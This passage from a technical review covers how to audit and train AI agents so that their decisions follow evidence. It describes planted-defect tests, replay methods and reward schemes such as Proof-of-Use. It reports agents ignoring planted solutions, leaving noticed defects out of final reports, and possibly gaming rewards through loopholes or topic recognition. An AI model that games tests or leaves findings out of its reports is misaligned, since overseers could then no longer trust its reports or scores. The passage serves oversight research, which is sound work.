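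Inserting the passage avoided that ambiguity but exposed a different failure. In 19 of Nemotron's 51 runs with the decisive passage, the agent kept searching until it reached its limit and then returned no answer. It gave a readable answer in 26 runs, and 21 of those answers were right. Accuracy across all 51 runs would therefore make the agent look far less responsive to evidence than it was.

An answer already in the conversation can also weaken an agent's response to evidence. In a larger experiment without search tools, Pagadala and colleagues gave four models passages that contained the correct answer. Nemotron was right 73.2% of the time, but only 57.2% when the conversation contained its own wrong answer, confidently stated, and 40.3% when a user insisted on that answer. The confident wrong answer lowered the accuracy of the other three models by at most two points. An agent may respond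 to a bad report at the start of its inquiry but not after it has drafted a recommendation to sign, so an overseer should test it at both stages.

In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) studied tasks closer to business decisions. Their agents issue refunds and carry out product recalls in the simulated back office of an online retailer. Canale and Soulis selected 62 failed runs, all on tasks that the agent failed repeatedly. Another model, which knew that the run had failed, replaced one of the agent's actions, and the agent continued from there. When the new action made the agent read something it had skipped, the success rate was 41 percentage points higher than when the agent's own action was replayed. These agents had failed because they didn't look for the missing fact, which they could often use once they had it.

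### Findings that agents see but don't use

Agents also ignore evidence in plain view. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (Engländer, Althammer et al., 2026) planted complete task solutions where agents would come across them. On Terminal-Bench, the agents saw the solution file in 79–81% of runs but opened or ran it in only 37–50%. On AppWorld, a set of everyday tasks such as managing emails, the command-line help listed a command that "returns the complete solution to this task". The agents saw this text in over 90% of runs but used the command in fewer than 7%.

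The agents were able to use the solutions. One model ran the file in 95% of runs when the instructions told it to. A general reminder, given when the file first appeared, to consider whether anything it had seen was relevant raised its use of the file from 37% to 53%.

An agent might ignore a ready-made solution because it thinks it should do the work itself, a reason that wouldn't explain ignoring a defect. A language model that read the agents' reasoning found this explanation in at most 5% of the cases where they ignored the solution. Usually the agents didn't mention the solution in their reasoning, or mentioned it and continued without using it.

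Training also affected whether agents used what they found. Engländer and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of a model on AppWorld tasks and another on a broader set of terminal tasks. On AppWorld, the first copy solved more tasks per attempt (44.2% compared with 34.5%) but used the planted solution less often (3.7% compared with 6.3%). They trained both copies on successful attempts, without rewarding diligence records, but the result shows that better scores can accompany less attention to unexpected findings.

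Even an agent that reads a planted defect may leave it out of its report. In one of the reviews by Smyth and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 read all four files with planted defects in full but reported only two of the defects. *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (2026) describes a group of agents in which Claude Opus 4.7 accurately recorded a planted contradiction in a private note. The group's final report didn't flag the contradiction, so an overseer who read only the report would conclude that no agent had noticed it.

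### How an intervention test can mislead

Deleting one piece of evidence at a time can miss evidence that matters if another piece supports the same decision. Suppose a failed inspection and a customer's lawsuit each give the agent enough reason to decline. Deleting either one changes nothing because the other remains. Only deleting both shows that the agent was relying on evidence.

Evidence that matters only in combination causes the reverse problem. In the earlier example, the agent must know both which batch the valves came from and which batch is faulty. If they are the same batch, deleting either fact makes the agent sign, which makes each fact seem fully responsible for the agent declining, yet adding either fact alone to an empty file changes nothing, which makes each seem useless.

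*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses the *Shapley value* for such cases, which averages what each item contributes over every order in which the items could be added. In the batch example, the first fact to arrive contributes nothing and the second changes the decision, so each gets half the credit. The inspection and the lawsuit also get half each, because whichever comes first changes the decision. In a simulation where an outcome went wrong only if two steps both failed, Shah's method gave those steps 0.44 and 0.45 and an irrelevant step about 0. Shah tested the method's accuracy only on synthetic models. The number of possible combinations grows quickly, reaching 1,024 for ten documents, so in practice the method samples orders at random.

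Random variation can look like a response to evidence. When Pagadala and colleagues reran the Qwen3.5 agent with nothing changed, its accuracy went from 29% to 25%, and only 51% of the first 50 pages it had retrieved came up again. When they added a wrong guess to the conversation, 52% of the pages came up again, so the guess had no visible effect on this measure. An overseer who saw only that about half the pages had changed after the guess would have wrongly concluded that the agent was responding to it.

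Setting a model's sampling randomness to zero doesn't fully solve this because hosted models still vary between runs, as Shah notes. Even on a repeatable system, an irrelevant edit can change one word of a query and lead the search in a different direction. The overseer therefore needs to measure how much the agent's behavior changes after irrelevant edits, as well as between unchanged reruns.

Restarting a run also gives the agent another chance at every later step. In the back-office experiment, replaying the agent's own action from a randomly chosen step led to success 27.7% of the time, although all of the original runs had failed. Canale and Soulis therefore run five replays with the correction and five without it, all from the same step, and subtract the second success rate from the first. Without this comparison, changing an early, irrelevant document could seem to have fixed the decision.

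Deleting a document also shortens the text, which can itself affect the model. *IG-Search* (2026), which uses such comparisons during training, got better results when it replaced documents with random ones than when it left the space empty. The overseer could replace a supplier file with an equally long report on another company's office furniture.

An unchanged decision can also be the right response. Suppose 2% of suppliers are defective, and an inspection fails 90% of defective suppliers and 10% of sound ones. A failed inspection then raises the chance of a defect from 2% to about 16%. If the firm should decline only when that chance reaches 25%, an agent that signs despite the failed inspection has weighed it correctly. Before planting a finding, the overseer has to calculate whether it should change the decision, given everything else in the file.

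Planted findings may look artificial, so an agent may have good reason to distrust them. If the overseer adds a hidden loan to the balance sheet but not to the interest payments, a careful agent may treat the entry as a typing error. Engländer and colleagues looked for suspicion in the agents' written reasoning and found no case in which an agent took the planted solution for a trap. Renaming the file from "solution.sh" to "README.md" also made almost no difference. These results are reassuring, but an agent could be suspicious without writing it down, and a forged set of accounts gives it more grounds for suspicion than a file of commands does.

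Scoring errors can make an effect appear where there is none. In a side test by Pagadala and colleagues, a small model scored 154 out of 400 without a wrong guess in the conversation and 0 out of 400 with one. Every answer marked wrong was actually correct but ended with a source label that the scoring program didn't accept. Once the team removed the labels, all 800 answers were scored as correct.

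### A test protocol

An overseer could test the supplier agent as follows.

1. Choose a finding that should change the decision, using payoffs set by the firm. Plant it consistently in every document that would mention it.
2. Prepare four versions of a sound supplier's file: the original, one with the clean report reworded, one with the report replaced by an irrelevant document of similar length, and one with the decisive bad finding.
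3. Restore the agent to the same step each time, with a fixed document collection in place of live search. Check that nothing has changed except the chosen document and those edited to match it.
4. Run each version 20 times. Record whether the finding appeared in the search results, whether the agent opened it, whether its notes mention it, and what it decided. Count runs that end without a decision separately.
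5. If the agent rarely responds, repeat the test with the finding placed directly in its context. If the agent then declines, the fault lies in its searching or reading. If it still signs, it is ignoring the result.
6. Repeat the test with a defective supplier. Replace the bad finding with a good one, and in another version delete every source of the bad finding together. An agent that uses evidence should now sign, while one that declines everything will not.

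The unchanged files also reveal false alarms. *EngTrace* (2025), which plants errors in engineering solutions, counts an error as caught only if the checker flags the altered step but not the original. The agent's reason for objecting also matters. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), which tests whether models notice outdated clauses, one reviewer objected to 43% of correct answers in one condition, but to only 4% on the grounds that a clause was no longer valid.

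Suppose the agent declines in 2 of 20 runs with the original file, 3 of 20 with the reworded report, 3 of 20 with the irrelevant document, and 17 of 20 with the failed inspection. The failed inspection then raises the rate of declining by 70 percentage points over the reworded report, with a standard error of about 11 points. With only five runs per version, the same rates would have a standard error of about 23 points, which is small enough to detect a large response in one file but too large to compare two fairly similar agents.

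Testing the four versions takes 80 runs per supplier, not counting the repeats in steps 5 and 6. That is too many to do for every contract, so the overseer would test a random sample of files and, as with the audits discussed earlier, keep the agent from knowing which ones.

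## Rewarding evidence that changes the decision

The test protocol examines an agent that has finished training. A developer could also run such tests during training and reward the agent for passing, but this would reinforce any behaviour that passes, whatever the reason. Suppose the developer plants a hidden loan in some suppliers' accounts and rewards the agent for declining those suppliers. The agent can earn the reward by reading the accounts carefully or, if the planted loans never show up in the interest payments, by looking for that mismatch. The pass rate would rise either way, but an agent that relied on the mismatch would miss real loans, whose interest payments do match.

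### How Proof-of-Use scores a run

Ma and colleagues designed Proof-of-Use to train agents out of tool-call hacking, and its reward includes a small replay test. After each tool call, the agent states whether the results helped and cites the documents that helped. The reward is the average of three parts, or −1 if the run is badly formatted.

One part is the citation score, +1 or −1 for each step, averaged over the run.

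Another part is the *evidence-sensitive reward*,

s × (q′ − q),

where q is the model's probability of saying "yes, this helped" after the real results, and q′ is the same probability after the training program has altered them.

- If the verdict was yes, the program replaces the cited documents with text on an unrelated topic. Here s is −1, so the agent gains if its probability falls.
- If the verdict was no, the program picks one returned document at random and replaces its content with a passage that a language model wrote to look relevant. Here s is +1, so the agent gains if its probability rises.

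An agent earns 0.7 if its probability drops from 0.9 to 0.2 when it loses its cited documents, but only 0.05 if the probability drops to 0.85. The program tests one step per run, chosen at random from those with valid citations. The test takes little compute because it only needs the probability of a single word.

The remaining part scores the answer:

α × support + (1 − α) × correctness.

For support, a judge model rates from 0 to 1 how well the cited documents back the answer. For correctness, a judge compares the answer with the known one. The weight α depends on c, a running average of correctness:

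α = 1 / (1 + e^(−κ(τ − c))).

The constant τ sets the value of c at which α equals one half, and κ sets how steeply α falls. With τ = 0.5 and κ = 10, for example, α drops from 0.88 when c is 0.3 to 0.12 when c is 0.7. The agent therefore learns mostly from support while few of its answers are right, and mostly from correctness once more of them are.

The formula gives an agent a strong reason to search even when it already knows the answer. A correct answer given without any search gets no citation or support score, and the replay test can't be applied to it, so its reward is at most 1/3. The same answer after a well-cited search can earn up to 1.

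### Results against DeepResearcher+

Ma and colleagues used Proof-of-Use to train a 7-billion-parameter model on two sets of multi-step questions, HotpotQA and 2Wiki. They compared it with DeepResearcher+, their retrained version of DeepResearcher, which had the same tools but the usual reward for format and correct answers. A judge model scored Proof-of-Use at 67.2 on HotpotQA and DeepResearcher+ at 61.7. On 2Wiki, the scores were 78.0 and 67.4. Proof-of-Use also led by 4.2 to 8.5 points on five question sets it hadn't been trained on.

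The lead doesn't seem to come from answers that merely please judges, which is a risk of training against one. Proof-of-Use also did better on all seven sets by F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, although by only 0.6 points on one of them.

However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. Before reinforcement learning, the Proof-of-Use agent imitated worked examples by GPT-5 that followed the citation protocol, whereas Ma and colleagues trained DeepResearcher+ from scratch. Imitation alone can't account for the result, since the agent scored only 45.5 and 41.9 on the two main sets after that stage, but it may have given reinforcement learning a better start.

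Ma and colleagues also changed parts of the reward. Testing two steps per run instead of one made training steadier and raised the final score. A fixed mix of support and correctness slowed learning, and performance leveled off lower. Without the support score, training was unstable and often collapsed. They report these results as training curves without final scores, so the size of each effect is hard to judge.

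Ma and colleagues never measure how often the trained agent's final answers change when the evidence changes. The closest test is the experiment that replaced search results with the word "content". Unlike DeepResearcher, the Proof-of-Use agent marked the result as unhelpful and said it would try another tool, but again they give one example and no counts. Marking irrelevant text as unhelpful is also almost exactly what the reward trained the agent to do. The irrelevant tool that had hurt DeepResearcher lowered the Proof-of-Use agent's scores by only 1.7 and 0.4 points, which shows better tool choice but doesn't show that its answers follow the evidence.

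### A helpful report can still go unused

The evidence-sensitive reward tests the agent's verdict on the documents, not its decision. For a supplier agent, the difference would look like this:

| Report the agent reads | Correct verdict on helpfulness | Agent that uses evidence | Agent that always signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valves passed the pressure test | Yes | Signs | Signs |
| Valves failed the pressure test | Yes | Declines | Signs |
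| Inventory of office furniture | No | Looks for another report | Signs |

When the verdict is yes, the test replaces the inspection report with an unrelated document, such as the furniture inventory. An agent can pass by recognising the document's topic, without understanding whether the valves passed or failed.

If α has fallen to zero and the agent that always signs gives perfect verdicts and citations, its average reward is (1 + 1 + 0.8)/3 = 0.93, while a careful agent earns 1. That lead of 0.07 is less than half the 0.16 lead in the first section, under the ordinary reward with λ = 0.2. The support score might not expose this agent either, because the judge is given only what the agent cites. The agent could cite a favourable press release and leave out the failed test.

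The planted passages create a different problem. They need only look relevant, so some will be false, and the agent's reward rises with how confidently it calls them helpful. This is partly defensible, because an agent can't tell from the text alone that a plausible inspection report is forged, and it can call the report helpful and still look for confirmation. But the formula doesn't reward it for looking. The formula also favours confidence, since an agent that is 60% sure a document helped, and reports that figure, can receive at most 0.6.

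A developer could apply the same kind of test to the decision. Let A be the probability that the agent signs after a clean report, B the probability after a failed test, and C the probability after a reworded clean report. A suitable reward would be

(A − B) − |A − C|.

An agent earns 1 if it uses the evidence, and 0 if it always signs or if it declines after both the failed test and the rewording. The developer would have to choose findings that should change the decision, or training could produce an agent that declines after a single complaint. Each test would also require continuing the run to a decision several times, which takes far more compute than reading the probability of one word.

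Two later designs test more than the agent's verdict. *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents* (2026) compares how likely the agent's next reasoning and search query are with the retrieved text visible and with it hidden. This needs no extra run, but an agent could probably score well by repeating the document. For example, an agent is far more likely to write "The report says the valves failed, but I will sign" when it can see the report.

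*Search-G1* (2026) rewards an agent when deleting the evidence affects its answer, but only on questions the current model can't answer without searching. It reports stronger dependence on evidence and fewer searches than its main comparison methods. But in the supplier example, such a reward would give little or no credit for inspecting a sound supplier, because the agent would sign correctly without the report.

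### Rewarding what a search teaches the model

Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward*, reward each search for how much it improves the model's chance of giving the right answer. Their program samples twelve answers with the retrieved text in view and twelve without it, and groups answers that mean the same thing. It could then reward the drop in entropy across the groups. But a misleading document can make a model confidently wrong, and that also lowers the entropy. Hu and colleagues therefore use

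r = log p(correct answer with the evidence) − log p(correct answer without it),

and add λ times the average r to one point for a correct final answer.

Suppose the question is whether a supplier is sound, and the agent's sampled answers match the true odds. A perfect check earns log(1/0.8) = 0.22 if the supplier is sound and log(1/0.2) = 1.61 if it is defective. The average is 0.50 nats, which equals the 0.72 bits of information gain in the earlier table. The reward therefore has the same weakness as information gain, because the agent would also earn something, on average, for looking up the certificate that only a fifth of sound suppliers hold, even though the result can't change the decision.

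This formula rewards learning. If the answers were "sign" and "decline" instead, it would come closer to rewarding better decisions. An agent that signs whatever it reads would earn nothing from r, because the evidence wouldn't change its answers.

For a model with 3 billion parameters, average accuracy over seven question sets was 29.9% without the information reward and 34.6% with λ = 0.6. The other weights gave less:

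| λ | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 29.9% | 32.7% | 31.5% | 34.6% | 30.4% | 32.0% |

Every positive weight gave better results than a weight of zero, so the reward probably helps. But the jumps between neighbouring weights suggest that chance alone can move the average by a couple of points. If so, the result at the best weight overstates the gain.

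The text used for comparison also matters. *IG-Search*, which computes a similar gain, reached an average accuracy of 43.0% when the comparison text was random documents, 41.4% when it was poor matches for the same query, and 40.3% when it was left empty.

### Crediting the search that found the evidence

Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, reward searches for finding evidence that each question is known to require. Every training question comes with a list of subquestions and the Wikipedia passages that answer them. Let φ be the share of subquestions for which the agent has retrieved all the necessary passages. A search earns

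max(0, φ after the search − highest φ so far),

so finding the same passage again earns nothing. A stricter version credits a subquestion only once the agent also has the evidence for the subquestions that lead up to it. If three subquestions form a chain and the agent has evidence for the first and third, φ is 2/3 in the basic version and 1/3 in the strict one.

Huang and colleagues also varied which actions receive the credit. With a reward for answers alone, their 4-billion-parameter model averaged an F1 of 51.3. Adding the basic credit to the reward for the whole run raised F1 to 52.6, and giving the credit only to the query that found the evidence raised it to 54.3. When they shuffled the credit among different attempts at the same question, F1 fell to 52.2. So roughly two thirds of the gain depended on crediting the right search, which an ordinary reward for the whole run can't do.

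The agent learned to find more evidence but showed little sign of using it better. On 1,200 separate questions, average coverage rose from 27.5% to 32.0%, while searches per question barely changed, from 2.45 to 2.55. When the two agents had found equal shares of the evidence, their answers were about equally good.

A developer of a supplier agent would first have to list the decisive facts for each training file. Even then, an agent that found the failed pressure test and signed anyway would still be rewarded for finding it. *EG-GRPO* (2026) follows a similar rule and uses a language model to decide which retrieved text first supports each required fact.

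### Scoring a choice by the evidence behind it

In *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) reward agents for sharing information and, separately, for choosing well with the information they have. Two to four agents must pick the best of four options. Each option has five ratings of −1, 0 or 1, and the best option is the one with the highest total. Each agent sees only some of the ratings. The game is simple enough that a program can calculate exactly how likely each option is to be the best, given the ratings an agent holds.

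A statement is worth the amount by which it reduces the team's *surprisal*,

Φ = −Σ log₂ P(best option, given what agent i knows),

summed over the agents. If a rating raises this probability from 1/4 to 1/2 for two listeners, it is worth 2 bits, before a discount for messages that may not arrive.

The program compares every statement with the ratings the speaker received at the start or from teammates. Repeating something everyone knows earns no information credit and incurs a penalty of 0.01. An invented rating incurs a further penalty of 0.04. Even a correct guess earns no credit if the speaker had no evidence for it, whereas a check for truth alone would reward that guess.

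To reward the use of information, the program has each agent privately report its choice and the total of each option's known ratings. The agent's reward is the probability that its choice is the best option, given what it knows, plus the share of totals it calculated correctly. It therefore gets more credit for a sensible choice that turns out wrong than for a poor choice that turns out right.

Of these three designs, only this one directly rewards using the evidence to make better decisions. It would need to account for payoffs before it could score supplier decisions. Without them, if the chance of a defect were 30%, signing would earn 0.7 and declining 0.3, even though signing would lose the firm 20 on average.

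Chen and colleagues tested three trained models on seven other collaboration tasks. The information rewards added an average of 3.0 to 3.6 points per task, depending on the model, compared with training on the team's final result alone. A separate analysis of three of the tasks found that agents ignored their teammates' input in 22.8% of conversations, down from 26.3% before training. The rate of repeated steps stayed at about 85%, even though repetition had lost the agents points in the game, so not every habit carried over to the new tasks. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a setting where all the facts are known, which is never the case with a real supplier.

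### Learning to check from a stronger model

A developer can also teach checking by example. Luo and colleagues let a smaller model, the student, work on a terminal task until it had its first complete solution. A stronger model, GLM-5.2, then took over from there, with instructions to check the solution, repair any fault and check again. They kept only the runs that ended with a correct solution, removed the instructions from them, and trained the student to imitate the stronger model's part of each run.

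The student thus learns to check the kind of mistakes it makes itself. Luo and colleagues compared this with ordinary imitation, in which the stronger model does the whole task. These are the shares of TerminalBench 2.1 tasks solved:

| Student | Before training | After imitating whole runs | After imitating checks on its own attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.6% | 27.7% | 36.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 46.4% | 55.1% | 63.3% |
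| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 38.2% | 45.3% | 49.8% |

The method raised scores by 9.7 to 16.9 points. It also did much less harm than imitating whole runs on the software repair tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Imitating whole runs lowered the three students' scores there by 25.9, 6.4 and 12.3 points, while imitating checks lowered the smallest student's score by 2.2 points and raised the others' by 2.2 and 4.3.

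Better checking explains only part of the improvement. On average, 5.5 points came from better first solutions and 7.2 from what the agents did afterwards. In an experiment with the smallest student, starting from its own attempts gave 33.3%, compared with 29.2% when the stronger model also made the first attempt. Starting from the attempts of two other students gave results in between, but these varied too much between runs to rank reliably.

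The student imitates examples and isn't scored on its checking, so it has no checking score to exploit. But the examples can still include useless checks. If the student's first solution was already correct, any check that left it unchanged would pass the filter, even one that could not have found a fault. The method also depends on a scoring program that can determine whether the final result is correct, which developers have for terminal tasks but not for suppliers.

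### Reward the test or hold it back

Putting a test in the reward can improve every agent trained on it, but passing the test is then weaker evidence about any one agent. Suppose half of a developer's candidate agents would act on a bad inspection report, and these agents pass a test 95% of the time, while the others pass 10% of the time. If the developer has never trained on the test, an agent that passes has about a 90% chance of being one that would act on a bad report.

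Suppose the developer does train on the test, and the share of agents that act on bad reports rises to 80%, but the others learn to pass 90% of the time. The typical agent is better than before, but an agent that passes has only an 81% chance of acting on bad reports. If training had taught agents to pass without making any of them better, that chance would be 51%, and the test would be almost useless.

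Holding a test back keeps its results informative, but they improve nothing until someone acts on them. Reusing the test also makes it less informative. If the developer keeps retraining until a version passes, even agents that ignore evidence will eventually pass. If each such version has a 10% chance of passing, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten will pass. The developer therefore needs fresh test files for each round.

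It makes sense to train and audit a supplier agent with different tests. The developer could train it with a lightweight test like the one in Proof-of-Use, then audit it by replacing a clean report with a failed one and checking its decision. An agent that had only learned to recognise a document's topic would pass in training and fail the audit. An audit based only on transcripts is weaker because a transcript may not show whether the grader caused an answer (*Just Ask Jev*, 2026). *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) finds reward-seeking in frontier models and an upward trend across a production training run.

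Random sampling makes either kind of test practical. Proof-of-Use picks the step to test after the agent has acted, so the agent can't limit its careful work to the steps that will be tested. In an audit, checking 60 randomly chosen files gives a 95% chance of finding at least one case of a fault that affects 5% of files, provided the test detects the fault whenever it is present. Sampling doesn't help if the test has a loophole, because an agent that judges documents by topic alone passes on every step.

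Checks against the log are safer to include in the reward than most tests. If an agent earns credit for a search only when the log contains it, the agent can't get credit for an invented search, though it may still run searches that have no effect on its decision. This works only if the tools write the log and the agent can neither edit it nor create its own sources.
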